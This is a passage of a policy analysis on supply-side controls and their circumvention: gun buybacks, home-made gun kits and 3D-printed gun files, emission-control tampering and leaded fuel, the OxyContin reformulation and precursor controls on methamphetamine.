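Firearm deaths were already falling before the reforms, and the dispute is about whether the reforms made them fall faster. Chapman and colleagues found in 2016 that firearm deaths had fallen by 3% a year before 1997 and by about 5% a year afterwards. Suicides and homicides without guns, which had been rising, also began to fall after 1997, so they could not say whether the laws caused the faster decline. The fall in these other deaths does count against large-scale switching from guns to other methods.

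The economists Leigh and Neill compared Australian states and found that firearm suicides fell most where people handed in the most guns. They estimated that the buyback cut firearm suicides by almost 80%, which seems too high because the total national fall over the first decade was only about two-thirds. Baker and McPhedran, researchers with links to shooting organisations, projected the earlier trends forward and found no effect on homicide. Firearm suicides fell below their projection, but they thought other social changes might explain this.

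Supporters of Australia's reforms mainly cite the fall in mass shootings. The country had 13 with at least five deaths in the 18 years up to Port Arthur, and then none until 2018. Sceptics point to New Zealand, which kept semi-automatic rifles legal and also had no such shooting for two decades before the Christchurch attack of 2019. After gunmen killed 15 people at Bondi Beach in December 2025, the Australian government announced another national buyback.

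A buyback on this scale would be hard to repeat in the United States. A fifth of the American stock is about 80 million guns, possibly more, and buying them at $500 each would cost about $40 billion. Any compulsory scheme would also have to pass the common-use test.

### Kits that bypassed the dealer

Dealer licensing works only if buyers need a dealer. From about the mid-2010s, companies sold kits of gun parts, some nearly complete, for customers to finish at home. Some sellers argued that a kit was not yet a "firearm" and so needed no licence, background check or serial number. Hobbyists enjoyed building the guns, but the kits also suited people who could not pass a check. Police sent about 1,600 home-made guns for tracing in 2017 and more than 19,000 in 2021.

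In 2022 the ATF issued a rule that the Gun Control Act of 1968 covers kits that a buyer can readily turn into a working gun. Manufacturers and owners sued, but the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the rule 7–2 in *Bondi v. VanDerStok* (2025). Justice Gorsuch reasoned that people often use words such as "weapon" for unfinished objects whose purpose is clear. The Act also treats a starter pistol as a firearm, although someone has to convert it before it can fire a bullet.

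The Court decided only that the Act covers at least some kits. Others may need so much work to finish that the rule cannot cover them. The justices did not consider whether the rule violates the Second Amendment. In August 2026 Reed O'Connor, a federal judge in Texas, held that it does, because Americans have made their own guns since before the country's founding. His order protects only the company Defense Distributed and members of the Second Amendment Foundation, and it covers only some of the company's products. A lawyer for Everytown, a gun-control group, called the decision "egregiously wrong" and said that nobody has a right to buy an untraceable kit without a background check (The Daily Record, *Biden-era 'ghost guns' restrictions are unconstitutional, judge rules*, 2026).

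The dispute does not follow party lines exactly. The Trump administration decided in the spring to keep the rule's definitions, and Gun Owners of America said gun owners felt betrayed, according to Daily Caller News Foundation's *Trump DOJ Keeps Biden-Era Gun Rule*. In September a judge appointed by President Trump struck down Delaware's own ban on unfinished parts, and the state has asked her to reconsider.

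Police sent nearly 27,500 home-made guns for tracing in 2023, after the federal rule had taken effect. These were about 4% of all guns traced that year, so most criminals still used guns made by licensed firms. The share is much higher in California, which regulates dealers strictly. Displacement could explain this, but police in California may also look harder for home-made guns.

### Gun files and free speech

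Gun designs can be shared as digital files without passing through a shop or a port. In 2013 the Texas company Defense Distributed published the design of a plastic pistol that a 3D printer could make. People downloaded it about 100,000 times in two days, before the State Department invoked arms-export rules and the company took it down. The company sued, and the federal government settled in 2018. *Is Code Protected Speech?* (2026) recounts that New Jersey then made it a crime to give such files to anyone in the state who is not a licensed gun maker. Defense Distributed now screens out people in New Jersey who have no federal licence.

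The company argues that its files are information, which the First Amendment protects like a book of instructions. People can study and alter the files, and many who download a design never make a gun. New Jersey argues that a file someone can feed into a printer works more like a part of the gun than a book about it, and that it lets people make guns when a dealer would refuse to sell to them.

In the Third Circuit's *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026), three judges held that the First Amendment does not cover purely functional code that has no actual or intended expressive use. They upheld the dismissal of the case because the company's complaint did not give enough detail to tell whether the First Amendment covered its code, which ranged from plain text files to designs ready for a 3D printer. The company had declined the trial judge's invitation to add that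 detail.

Both sides have overstated the ruling. Everytown Law presents it as a finding that the constitution does not prevent states from regulating files for 3D-printing guns. The Second Amendment Foundation's *SAF Files Petition for Rehearing in New Jersey 3D Printing Lawsuit* (2026) says that the ruling rested largely on legal technicalities. The judges set a demanding test for treating code as speech, but they did not decide whether New Jersey's law would be valid if some of the files passed it. Other appeals courts had treated code as speech in 2000 and 2001, and one of them still upheld limits on distributing it because of what the code did.

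In August 2026 Defense Distributed (2026) asked the Supreme Court to decide whether the First Amendment covers code that communicates something, without further proof that the code is expressive. The answer would also matter for other code, including the weights of AI models. The Court told New Jersey to respond in September (Edwards, 2026, *SCOTUS Directs New Jersey AG to Respond in 'Code Is Speech' Case*), but that does not mean it will hear the case.

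A win for New Jersey would not remove the copies people already have, so states have looked for other gatekeepers. Prosecutors in Manhattan found hundreds of gun-part designs on Thingiverse, a large file-sharing site, and the site then began using automated tools to remove them, according to *Daring AM*. California is suing a library of gun files, and San Diego County is suing a maker of printer filament, the plastic that 3D printers use. But law enforcement officials say kits are far more common than fully printed guns, according to the Los Angeles Times' *New California ghost gun lawsuit takes aim at company* (2026).

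### Duties on printer makers

In May 2026 New York became the first state to place a legal duty on makers of 3D printers. New printers will have to check each design against a library of gun parts and refuse those that look too similar. The law also makes it a crime to share plans for illegal guns, according to *As California Debates AB 2047, New York’s Law Targeting 3D Printed Guns*. The printer requirement will start in 2029 at the earliest, or later if a study group finds that the technology is not ready.

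California followed in September, and its final law is weaker than the original bill. Its requirements apply only if ASTM International, a private standards body, publishes a standard for the technology and the state's justice department then finds it feasible. Legislators dropped fines of up to $25,000 and a requirement that makers certify each model, according to *California Signs 3D Printer Gun-Blocking Bill Into Law* (2026). Colorado and Washington are considering similar rules, according to TechRadar's *California will force 3D printer makers to block firearm printing*.

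Supporters call this an "upstream" approach because one rule for printer makers would reach people who ignore the laws on home-made guns. The NRA's lobbyist replies that such measures restrict only people who obey the law. Even the head of a 3D-printing trade association that supports both states' legislation expects criminals to get round the blocking software, and told the Los Angeles Times that it was "more of a political statement than anything else" (*In California and New York, a push to take aim at guns*, 2026). The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, expects the software to reject harmless pipes and wall hooks, and worries about printers sending private designs to be scanned.

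The blocking software would be a safeguard built into the printer, and an owner who wants to print a gun has a strong motive to bypass it. There are also more than three million 3D printers in the world already, and California's law does not apply to existing machines. If ASTM has published no standard by July 2029, the state no longer has to look for one.

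## Vehicle emission controls: safeguards that owners remove

Makers of 3D printers may one day have to add blocking software that some of their customers will want to remove. American car makers have had a similar problem since the mid-1970s, when they began fitting catalytic converters to meet federal limits on exhaust. A converter is a canister in the exhaust pipe that turns carbon monoxide, unburnt fuel and nitrogen oxides into less harmful gases. The owner pays for the converter, but nearly all the benefit goes to other people.

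Leaded petrol ruins converters because lead coats the catalyst and stops it working. Refiners had added lead since the 1920s as a cheap way to raise octane, a fuel's resistance to knocking in the engine. *Phasing Down Lead in Gasoline* (1985), published in the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) magazine *EPA Journal*, put emissions from cars with failed controls at 400% to 800% above those from cars with working converters. In 1973 the agency issued rules to ensure that drivers could buy unleaded petrol, which may contain only a trace of lead.

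To keep leaded petrol out of cars that needed unleaded, car makers had to fit a narrow filler neck that only a slim nozzle could enter, and petrol stations had to put wider nozzles on their leaded pumps. EPA's *Prohibition on Gasoline Containing Lead or Lead Additives for Highway Use* (1996) describes these rules and the "unleaded only" labels on the dashboard and beside the fuel cap. If an attendant put leaded petrol into a car that needed unleaded, the law held the station responsible. At self-service pumps, the neck and the labels were the only safeguards, and some owners got past the neck. EPA inspectors took samples at stations they suspected of selling leaded petrol through the slim nozzles.

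### Counting the drivers who got round the controls

In 1985 the EPA estimated that 16% of the vehicles that needed unleaded petrol were running on leaded. Its inspectors also examined parked and passing cars for damage to their emission controls.

| Survey | Vehicles | Tampered | Arguably tampered | Malfunctioning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1979 | 2,499 | 18% | 46.5% | 2.2% |
| Reported August 1984 | 1,800, in six states | more than 25% | not given | not given |
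| Reported November 1985 | 4,426, in 14 cities | 22% | 29% | 4% |

The first row comes from EPA's *Motor Vehicle Tampering Survey-1979* (1980), the second from the Christian Science Monitor's *News In Brief* (1984), and the last from the Los Angeles Times' *Smog Control Abuse Cited*. EPA Journal gave a figure of at least 28% in May 1985, probably from the six-state survey.

Inspectors counted a vehicle as tampered only if somebody had clearly removed or disabled at least one control. If they could not tell whether the damage was deliberate, they called it "arguably tampered". The true share in the 14-city survey could therefore lie between 22% and 51%, and a slightly stricter or looser inspector could change the reported share by several points. The surveys also covered different places and model years. Chance alone would rarely produce a six-point gap between samples this large.

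The Los Angeles Times gives two figures for misfuelling, 14% and one driver in six. The 14% figure probably covers every vehicle in the survey, including some light trucks that could legally use leaded petrol.

### Seven cents saved and nineteen lost

Leaded regular cost about 7 cents a gallon less than unleaded regular, but EPA estimated that using it in the wrong car cost the owner about 19 cents a gallon in poorer engine performance and extra maintenance. A driver who bought 500 gallons a year would save $35 at the pump but lose $95 in performance and maintenance. In the compliance condition, *s* was negative for most of these drivers, and they broke the rule because they thought *s* was positive.

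Drivers could easily misjudge the cost of using leaded fuel. They saw the saving every time they filled up, but the fouled spark plugs or corroded exhaust came months later, and they had no obvious reason to blame the fuel. Many also believed that modern engines needed lead. Some drivers may have saved money. Unleaded premium often cost 25 cents a gallon more than leaded regular, so a driver who would otherwise have bought premium came out about 6 cents a gallon ahead after paying for the extra upkeep.

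### Cutting the lead at the refinery

In 1979 the General Accounting Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, concluded in *EPA's Tampering and Fuel Switching Programs* that active enforcement against drivers who tampered would take a large staff and would probably be impractical for the federal government.

EPA already limited the lead that refineries could add to petrol, mainly to protect children's health. It set the 1982 limit of 1.10 grams per leaded gallon assuming that demand for leaded petrol would fall as older cars were scrapped. Because of misfuelling, EPA (1985) raised its projection of lead use in 1988 from 21.4 billion grams to 35.7 billion. It cut the limit to 0.50 grams in July 1985 and 0.10 grams in January 1986.

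Cutting the lead limit to 0.10 grams per gallon reduced the harm done by each gallon of leaded petrol put into a car that required unleaded, though even that amount could damage a catalytic converter. The cut also made leaded petrol more expensive to produce, because refiners had to raise the octane in more expensive ways. EPA expected this to remove the price gap that tempted drivers to use the wrong fuel. It was less sure that leaded would become the more expensive fuel at the pump, because stations used it as a "fighting grade", a cheap fuel to draw customers.

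The agency did not set the limit at zero because owners of older cars and farm machinery feared that their engine valves would wear out without lead. Tests gave this fear only slight support. In the 1960s the Ethyl Corporation, which made lead additives, compared 64 pairs of cars. Four cars on unleaded petrol and one on leaded needed new cylinder heads, but six on unleaded and 16 on leaded needed valve repairs. The US Army later ran 7,600 vehicles on unleaded petrol for three years and found only three cases of this valve wear. EPA believed that 0.04 to 0.07 grams of lead would protect any engine that needed it.

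### Trading and banking lead rights

Reducing lead cost some refineries more than others, so from 1982 EPA let them trade lead rights. A refinery could make a million gallons of gasoline with 1.3 grams of lead per gallon if it bought the rights from another that made a million gallons at 0.9 grams. In a typical quarter, about 75 percent of refineries bought or sold rights.

In 1985 EPA also let refineries that cut lead early bank their unused lead rights for later. GAO's *Vehicle Emissions* (1986) gives the example of a refinery that makes 100,000 gallons under a limit of 1.10 grams of lead per gallon. It may use 110,000 grams of lead but uses only 100,000 and banks the rest. The next quarter, the limit is 0.50 grams and the refinery makes 50,000 gallons. It may use 25,000 grams plus the 10,000 it banked, or 0.70 grams per gallon.

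EPA expected banking to save refiners about $226m without increasing the total lead they could use between 1985 and 1987. But banking delayed part of the reduction. By September 1985 refiners had banked about 9 billion grams of lead, as much as the new limit allowed in 90 billion gallons of gasoline.

Control at the point of supply still requires someone to check the firms, even when there are few of them. The scheme covered 195 refineries, plus blenders and importers, which sent EPA 724 reports for one quarter of 1985. GAO found that the agency checked the arithmetic in the reports but did not verify how much petrol the firms had made or how much lead they had used. One participant admitted overstating its production for a year, which had let it use about 300 million grams too much lead. EPA had identified 25 potential violations of the banking rules but acted on none because it had not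 yet written an enforcement policy. These failures were fairly cheap to fix, though, since an auditor could visit every refinery in the country.

### Estimated costs and benefits

EPA's estimates for 1986, the first full year of the 0.10-gram limit, were as follows.

| Item | $ million |
|---|---|
| Children's health | 600 |
| Less of the other exhaust pollutants | 222 |
| Vehicle maintenance | 914 |
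| Fuel economy | 187 |
| **Total benefits** | **1,924** |
| **Cost to refiners** | **608** |

The benefits were about three times the cost, and more than half of them, about $1.1bn, went to vehicle owners. The maintenance savings alone exceeded the cost of refining. Owners could already have saved much of this by buying unleaded petrol, so presumably they did not know about the savings or did not believe in them.

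EPA also predicted that 172,000 fewer children would have dangerous levels of lead in their blood in 1986. Its cost estimate, which came from a model of the refining industry, may have been wrong, but the estimated benefits were much larger than the cost.

GAO cites a much larger EPA estimate of $49bn in benefits against $3.5bn in costs for 1986 to 1992. Most of the benefits came from fewer heart attacks and strokes, because lead was thought to raise blood pressure. The evidence was new and covered only white men aged 40 to 59, and EPA's head of research called the causal link unproven. The agency did not rely on this evidence when it set the limit.

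### State inspections and the end of leaded petrol

In 1985 the federal ban on tampering covered garages, car dealers and fleet operators, but not private owners. State and local governments had to deal with private owners, and jurisdictions in 40 states made individuals liable for misfuelling or tampering. In Maryland, inspectors looked for tampering at routine emissions tests and whenever a car changed hands, and the police could also cite drivers. Owners who were caught paid a fine and had to replace the damaged controls. A new converter could cost $300.

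Periodic tests avoid the difficulty that English councils have with smoking chimneys, because owners must bring the car to the inspector. But most American programmes did not use this advantage. Of the about 46 million vehicles that had to be inspected, only about 11 million were subject to anti-tampering laws.

By 1988 lead use in petrol had fallen to less than 1% of its 1970 peak. Congress voted in 1990 to ban leaded petrol for road vehicles from the start of 1996, and by then it cost more than unleaded. Hardly anybody had a reason to misfuel, so EPA could drop the labels, the pump notices and the rule on nozzles for leaded fuel. The ban exempted aircraft, racing cars, boats and farm engines.

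### Diesel pickups with their controls removed

Diesel trucks brought the problem back, and this time refiners could not solve it, because nitrogen oxides form in the engine, mostly from nitrogen in the air rather than in the fuel. Newer diesel pickups have filters that trap soot, catalysts that break down nitrogen oxides, and an onboard diagnostic system that monitors these parts and warns the driver of faults. They emit about a fiftieth as much nitrogen oxide as was standard in the 1980s.

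Owners remove the controls to avoid the cost and time of maintaining them, to gain power or mileage, or to customise the truck. Jacobs (2026) reports in *Feds Won’t Pursue Criminal Charges Against Tuners for OBDII Tampering Anymore* that drivers also blame the equipment for poor reliability. Unlike the misfuellers of 1985, many of these owners probably save money. Reichley (2026) reports in *Enforcement rollback, Trump pardons for diesel ‘defeat devices’ raise pollution concern* that one business charged up to $4,500 a truck to disable the software that monitors the controls, and customers are unlikely to have paid that much without some benefit.

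EPA's *Tampered Diesel Pickup Trucks* (2020) estimated that owners had all the emission controls removed from 557,478 heavy pickups between 2009 and 2019. Removal almost always requires new engine software, and sellers lock each copy to one vehicle, so EPA counted one truck for each copy sold. EPA confirmed 352,109 trucks from company sales records. Where it had records only from distributors, it assumed it had seen 25%, 50% or 75% of a product's sales and scaled the figure up, which added about 205,000 trucks.

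The total equals about 15% of the 3.8 million such trucks from model year 2003 or later that were registered in 2016. The confirmed trucks alone equal 9%. EPA warned that the total was not a national estimate of tampering, because it left out partial changes and 12 product lines for which the agency had no sales data. The true number is probably higher, although the extrapolated part is rough. EPA expected these trucks to emit 570,000 extra tons of nitrogen oxides over their lives, as much as nine million additional pickups with working controls would emit.

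About half the removals took place by the time the truck was three years old. *Trump issues Clean Air Act pardons for diesel mechanics* (Guillén, 2026) reports that many mechanics convicted of this work have said they were helping people who could not afford repairs. That may be true of older commercial trucks, but it is less likely for a nearly new pickup.

### Pursuing the sellers

The Clean Air Act now forbids anyone to remove emission controls. It also forbids making, selling or installing "defeat devices", parts or software whose main effect is to disable the controls. In 2020 the maximum fine for an individual who tampered was $4,819. Even that fine would deter an owner who gained $1,000 from removal, after paying the mechanic, only if the chance of paying it were above one in five.

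EPA therefore left most drivers to the states and pursued the sellers. It estimated that 557,478 trucks had had their emission controls removed, using products from 28 manufacturers whose sales records were evidence against them. EPA's *Rudy’s Performance Parts, Inc., and Aaron Rudolf Clean Air Act Settlement* and *Meyer Distributing Clean Air Act Settlement Summary* (2025) describe two of the largest settlements, with a parts maker in North Carolina and a national wholesaler.

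| Company | Sales period | Devices sold | Civil penalty | Penalty per device |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rudy's Performance Parts | 2014–2019 | over 250,000 | $7m | about $28 |
| Meyer Distributing | January 2018 – September 2020 | over 90,000 | $7.4m | about $82 |

A truck may need several devices, so these sales figures are not counts of trucks. Rudy's and its owner, Aaron Rudolf, also paid $3m in criminal fines. The civil penalty for Rudy's could have reached about $1.2bn at the 2020 maximum of $4,819 a device, but the company and Rudolf could not afford more than $7m, so Kraakman's point about wrongdoers who cannot pay applies.

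Both companies had to stop selling the devices, destroy their stock, end technical support and refuse warranty claims. Rudy's also had to keep its designs from passing to another firm. The companies had to tell known customers about the settlements, but nothing in them required those customers to restore their trucks.

Between 2020 and 2023 EPA completed 172 civil cases, with $55.5m in penalties, and 17 criminal cases, according to EPA's *National Enforcement and Compliance Initiative*. EPA also tried to make eBay act as a gatekeeper, and in 2023 the government sued the online marketplace over listings for defeat devices. A federal judge dismissed the case in 2024 because federal law shields websites from liability for what their users post.

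### The end of criminal cases

In January 2026 the Justice Department told federal prosecutors to stop bringing criminal charges over defeat devices and to drop pending cases. CBS News' *Justice Dept. kills cases cracking down on auto emissions cheating* reported that the order could affect more than a dozen prosecutions and over 20 investigations. Removing emission controls remains illegal, and the department said it would still bring civil cases "when appropriate".

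The department's stated reasons were consistent and fair prosecution, efficient use of its resources, and avoiding "overcriminalization" of environmental law. A legal argument from the appeal of Tracy Coiteux, a body-shop owner convicted by a jury of tampering, lay behind these reasons. The Clean Air Act makes it a crime to tamper with monitoring equipment that the law requires people to maintain. Coiteux's lawyers argued that onboard diagnostic software is not "required to be maintained", so tampering with it can only be a civil offence.

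EPA's career lawyers disagreed, arguing in an internal memo that Congress wanted vehicles to meet the standards in everyday use, not just when they left the factory. Andy Mergen, a former appeals lawyer at the department, told CBS News that the order amounted to admitting error in a case the government had won at trial. Mergen doubted that the department had followed its usual rigorous process for doing so. The appeals court had not ruled when the order came out.

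The trade association for makers of specialist car parts welcomed the change as an end to overly harsh penalties for violations that civil cases already address. The National Law Review's *DOJ Curbs Criminal Prosecutions for Motor Vehicle Tampering* (2026) partly supports this view, reporting that criminal cases made up only about 9% of the cases and 9% of the penalties in EPA's four-year campaign.

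But a prison sentence can deter a seller who expects never to pay a large fine. EPA warned Matt Geouge of North Carolina in 2015 that his products were illegal. He kept selling them, more than 14,000 in all, until a court sentenced him to a year in prison. Guillén reports that Geouge and Rudolf were among nine people whom President Trump pardoned in July 2026. Trump described their offence as "fixing their car", although EPA had begun its campaign against tampering during his first term.

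Laura Kate Bender of the American Lung Association told Reichley that emission standards "are only as good as their enforcement". Will Humble, who heads the Arizona Public Health Association, pointed out that the administration had weakened the law without the long process of changing a regulation. He did not expect lasting damage unless the next president has a similar agenda, because the rules still stand.

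### Inspections and power cuts

States could fill part of the gap, and California still enforces its own rules strictly (Roberts and Lockridge, *Justice Department Pulls Back on Criminal Prosecution of Diesel Emissions Deletes*, 2026). New Hampshire, by contrast, stopped enforcing its annual vehicle inspections in January 2026, before it had federal permission to end the accompanying emissions test. In August EPA proposed to exempt the state, and it aims to decide by the end of the year (New Hampshire Bulletin, *NH Republicans celebrate end of vehicle inspections as EPA head visits*, 2026). A resident with asthma is suing the state, with support from lawyers for the company that helped run the inspections.

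EPA may also remove a safeguard that automatically pushes owners to maintain their emission controls. Many diesel engines need a fluid that breaks down nitrogen oxides in the exhaust, and the owner has to keep buying it. If the tank runs dry or the system detects a fault, the engine loses power. In July 2026 EPA proposed to abolish these power cuts (Wolfe 2026, *EPA finally unveils relaxed NOx rule*).

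Truckers have a serious complaint about emission controls. Alaska Native News' *EPW Committee Advances Sullivan’s Cold Weather Diesel Reliability Act* (2026) reports that diesel exhaust fluid freezes and sensors fail in extreme cold, and that one truck shut down in a blizzard on a 400-mile Alaskan highway with a single petrol station. A Senate committee has approved a bill to exempt vehicles that work mainly in cold climates.

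EPA's proposal would instead end the power cuts everywhere. In NRDC's *Comments on Proposed Rule, Amendments and Nonconformance Penalties for Model Year 2027* (2026), environmental groups estimate that if only 2% of heavy road vehicles then ran without diesel exhaust fluid, they would emit an extra 2.4 to 4.3 million tons of nitrogen oxides between 2027 and 2055. That is up to 38% more than the groups would otherwise expect from heavy vehicles. The 2% is an assumption, and nobody knows how many owners would stop buying the fluid.

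## Opioids and drug ingredients: when the supply moves elsewhere

EPA's limits on lead in petrol held because American drivers had nowhere else to fill up. Drug users can often buy elsewhere, and some want the drug very badly. Two American cases show how long a point-of-supply control lasts in those conditions. In 2010 the maker of the painkiller OxyContin replaced it with a version harder to misuse. Since 1989 the federal government has restricted the legal ingredients that illegal laboratories use to make the stimulant methamphetamine.

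### The new OxyContin

OxyContin is a long-acting form of oxycodone, an addictive opioid painkiller related to morphine and heroin. Purdue Pharma launched it in 1996 and promoted it for many kinds of pain that doctors had rarely treated with opioids. In 2007 the company pleaded guilty to misleading people about the risk of addiction. By 2010 sales exceeded $3bn a year, and many people were taking the drug without a prescription or in ways doctors had not intended. Deaths from prescription opioids nearly quadrupled between 1999 and 2010.

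On 5 August 2010 Purdue stopped shipping the original OxyContin pill, and four days later it began shipping only a new version, which regulators had approved in April. The new pill had a built-in safeguard against the most dangerous kinds of misuse, and patients who took it as prescribed got the same relief at about the same price. Unlike old guns, the old pills ran out quickly, and by December 2011 they made up only 0.6% of OxyContin prescriptions.

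Some users got around the safeguard, but most seem not to have tried. In a national survey, misuse of OxyContin fell by about 40% between 2010 and 2014.

### The rise in heroin deaths

The national death rate from heroin changed little for a decade, then rose from 1.0 per 100,000 people in 2010 to 3.4 in 2014. People who could no longer misuse OxyContin may have turned to heroin, but the national rate alone cannot separate that effect from other changes around 2010.

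*Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes* (Alpert, Powell and Pacula, 2018) compared states to test whether the new OxyContin pill drove people to heroin. If it did, heroin deaths should have risen most where OxyContin misuse had been most common. Before 2010, states with high and low misuse had almost the same heroin death rates, and the rates moved in parallel. They began to diverge in 2011. For each percentage point of the population that stopped misusing OxyContin because of the new pill, heroin killed 3.1 more people per 100,000 in 2013, or about one extra death that year for every 320 people who stopped.

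Alpert and colleagues also estimated the national effect. The heroin death rate doubled between 2010 and 2013, and they calculate that it would have risen by only 21% without the new pill, which would therefore explain up to 80% of the increase. This estimate is less secure than the comparison between real states because it relies on a hypothetical state where nobody had misused OxyContin.

Evans, Lieber and Power (2018), in *How the Reformulation of OxyContin Ignited the Heroin Epidemic*, used monthly figures and a statistical test to find the month in which each trend changed most sharply. Oxycodone consumption stopped rising in August 2010, and heroin deaths began climbing in September. None of the seven other opioids that the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) tracks showed a similar downturn. Heroin deaths rose most in states that had both high oxycodone consumption and a high heroin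 death rate, a sign that heroin was easy to find.

Evans and colleagues found that a heroin death replaced each opioid death that the new pill prevented, so the displaced share, *d*, was about one. Alpert and colleagues also found no fall in total overdose deaths, but their estimates of the total are too imprecise to rule out a modest rise or fall.

A survey of 153 OxyContin users suggests why *d* was so high. A third had replaced OxyContin with other drugs, and 70% of that third had moved to heroin. If 70% of the people who give up one drug take up another, the benefit disappears once the new drug is about 1.4 times as deadly as the old one. Street heroin, which is of unknown strength, could easily be that much deadlier. Many Sri Lankans also switched after the pesticide bans, but mostly to far less lethal substances.

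### Other explanations for the rise

Some researchers think the move to heroin began earlier. *The effects of opioid policy changes on transitions from prescription opioids* finds only limited and mixed evidence that laws and new formulations caused the move, and cites studies that date it to before 2010. Heroin deaths did start to rise slowly in 2007, but Alpert and colleagues reply that this does not explain why the trend turned sharply upwards in 2010.

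Authorities were also closing "pill mills", clinics that handed out opioids with little medical supervision. Many were in Florida, which cracked down in 2010 and 2011. *Opioids and Chronic Pain* argues that the closures left many addicted people unable to get or afford prescription opioids, and treats the new OxyContin as a possible additional factor.

If the pill-mill closures were the main cause, the pattern across states should weaken without Florida. When Alpert and colleagues left Florida out, the estimated effect rose slightly, from 2.5 to 2.7 extra heroin deaths per 100,000 for each percentage point of earlier OxyContin misuse. It fell to 2.2 when they also left out Kentucky and West Virginia, where many of Florida's pills reportedly ended up. Earlier misuse of OxyContin predicted a rise in heroin deaths, but earlier misuse of painkillers in general did not, which is hard to explain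 by a cause that affected all prescription opioids. I think the case that the new pill led people to switch to heroin is fairly strong, although nobody can say exactly how many did.

### Fentanyl and the longer run

From about 2013, illegal suppliers increasingly mixed heroin with fentanyl, a much more potent synthetic opioid that is cheap to make. *The Evolving Consequences of OxyContin Reformulation on Drug Overdoses* (Powell and Pacula, 2021) extended the comparison of states to 2017. A state whose earlier OxyContin misuse was one standard deviation higher (0.23 percentage points) had 4.7 more overdose deaths per 100,000 people in 2017 because of the reformulation, compared with a national rate of about 22 that year. Nearly all the additional deaths involved synthetic opioids, and some also involved cocaine, which sellers or users had combined with fentanyl.

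If these estimates are right, *d* rose well above one. Powell and Pacula argue that the new pill enlarged the illegal market and that suppliers met the extra demand with fentanyl. *The opioid mortality epidemic in North America* also argues that fentanyl filled a gap left by shrinking supplies of prescription opioids, but it attributes this to all the restrictions of the period rather than the new pill alone.

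The estimate for 2017 is less certain than the one for 2013 because it relies on the assumption that nothing else made the high-misuse states diverge from the rest over seven years. For example, fentanyl reached eastern states first, which would distort the result if those states also had more OxyContin misuse. Powell and Pacula's results changed little when they adjusted for differences in population, age, race and immigration, but these adjustments may not capture how the local heroin trade worked.

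### Existing misusers and new ones

The new pill might still have done good by preventing new addictions, but this benefit builds up slowly, while the harm to people already addicted comes at once. Suppose switching causes 300 extra deaths a year among existing misusers, and the new pill keeps 2,000 people a year from becoming addicted, each of whom would have had a 1% chance of dying in any year. The pill then prevents about 20 deaths in the first year, 100 in the fifth, and 300 in the 15th, when the deaths prevented that year finally match the deaths caused.

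A real benefit might therefore not show up in seven years of death records, so Powell and Pacula also looked for an earlier sign, the number of people entering treatment for heroin or other opioids for the first time. If fewer people were becoming addicted, this number should have fallen in the states most affected by the new pill. They found no fall, and first-time admissions for heroin rose.

This test is not conclusive, because someone who had misused pills for years and sought treatment only after moving to heroin would also count as a first-time patient. Still, surveys after 2010 showed no decline in the share of Americans dependent on prescription opioids. The data do not yet show the hoped-for reduction in new addiction, and the change harmed people who were already addicted in 2010. Purdue had made the switch without public notice, so neither they nor treatment clinics had time to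 prepare.

### The 1995 action against two suppliers

OxyContin users switched to another drug because nobody else could supply the old pill, whereas methamphetamine producers found another source of their main ingredient. Few firms make that ingredient, because it takes a large industrial plant, so regulators can control the supply at those firms. Makers of ordinary cold medicines buy it legally. The first federal law, which took effect in 1989, controlled bulk sales of the ingredient but not all the products that contained it, and illegal producers turned to the uncontrolled products.

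A later law closed part of this gap and let the DEA shut down a distributor without proving criminal intent. In May 1995 the agency closed two suppliers that appear to have provided more than half of the ingredients used by illegal producers nationwide. Dobkin and Nicosia (2009) measured the effects in *The War on Drugs*. *Does Regulating Drug Precursors Affect Illicit Drug Markets* (Giommoni, Stuart Jepsen and Murray, 2025), a review of 26 studies, reports how quickly each measure recovered.

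| Measure | Change after the closures | Time to recover |
|---|---|---|
| Price | tripled | 4 months |
| Purity | fell from 90% to 20% | within 18 months |
| Hospital admissions | −50% | within 18 months |
| Treatment admissions | −35% | within 18 months |
| Felony methamphetamine arrests | −50% | within 18 months |

Methamphetamine use also fell by 55% among arrested people, a group that probably includes many heavy users. They do not seem to have switched to heroin or cocaine. Property and violent crime did not fall substantially, which is evidence against the view that methamphetamine use caused much of that crime.

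If the fall in hospital admissions shrank steadily from 50% to nothing over 18 months, the closures prevented about four and a half months' worth of admissions. That is a good result for action against two firms, even though the market recovered.

### Pharmacy limits and Mexican production

Each federal rule led methamphetamine producers to sources that the rules did not cover, and by the early 2000s many small laboratories relied on cold medicines from pharmacies. Between 2004 and 2006, 35 states limited how much of these medicines a customer could buy and made shops keep them out of reach. Most also required identification. Congress then set national limits in the Combat Methamphetamine Epidemic Act of 2005, which became law in March 2006, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Methamphetamine*. These controls made pharmacists responsible for restricting sales and made the medicines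 a little less convenient to buy for everyone with a cold.

Because the states acted at different times, Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg's *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective* (2013) could compare states that already had limits with those that did not. The paper estimated that the limits cut the number of methamphetamine laboratories by 36%. Domestic output fell less, by about 25%, because most of the laboratories that disappeared were small. Fewer laboratories also meant less toxic waste. But the paper found no rise in the drug's quality-adjusted price and no change in how often people tested positive at work or in hospital.

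Imports from Mexico made up the difference. Freylejer and Orr estimated in a 2023 study, described by Giommoni and colleagues, that the state limits more than doubled the cost of making methamphetamine in the United States. The imported share of the market rose from about 60% to between 75% and 85% in the areas nearest the Mexican border, and from 40% to between 60% and 75% in the areas farthest away.

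Unlike Dobkin and colleagues, Freylejer and Orr found that prices rose, by 30–35% near the border and 40–55% in the areas farthest from it. They calculated that prices would have risen several times as much without the extra imports. The two teams disagree about whether the limits raised the drug's price, but agree that imports undid much of the limits' effect.

Midgette and Reuter (2024) report that methamphetamine is now cheaper and more potent than in the early 1990s, before the DEA closed the two suppliers. It has also spread. *Changes in Stimulant Use Over Time* cites DEA data that methamphetamine seizures in Pennsylvania, far from the Mexican border, rose by 1,500% between 2008 and 2023. The drug had been scarce there, so the rise began from a low level, and seizures also depend on how hard the police look.

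### What makes a control last

Giommoni and colleagues examined 37 controls on drug ingredients, most of them American, and judged 14 effective. The 14 were the two closures of suppliers, five of the ten controls on wholesale trade and seven of the 25 on retail sales. Some of the effective retail controls only reduced the number of laboratories, as the American pharmacy limits did. The two closures were also dramatic enough to attract researchers, who may have ignored closures that achieved nothing.

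| Control | Drug | Effect in the United States | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal law, 1989 | Heroin | Price +93% | 2–5 years |
| Federal law, 1989 | Cocaine | Price +36% | 1–2 years |
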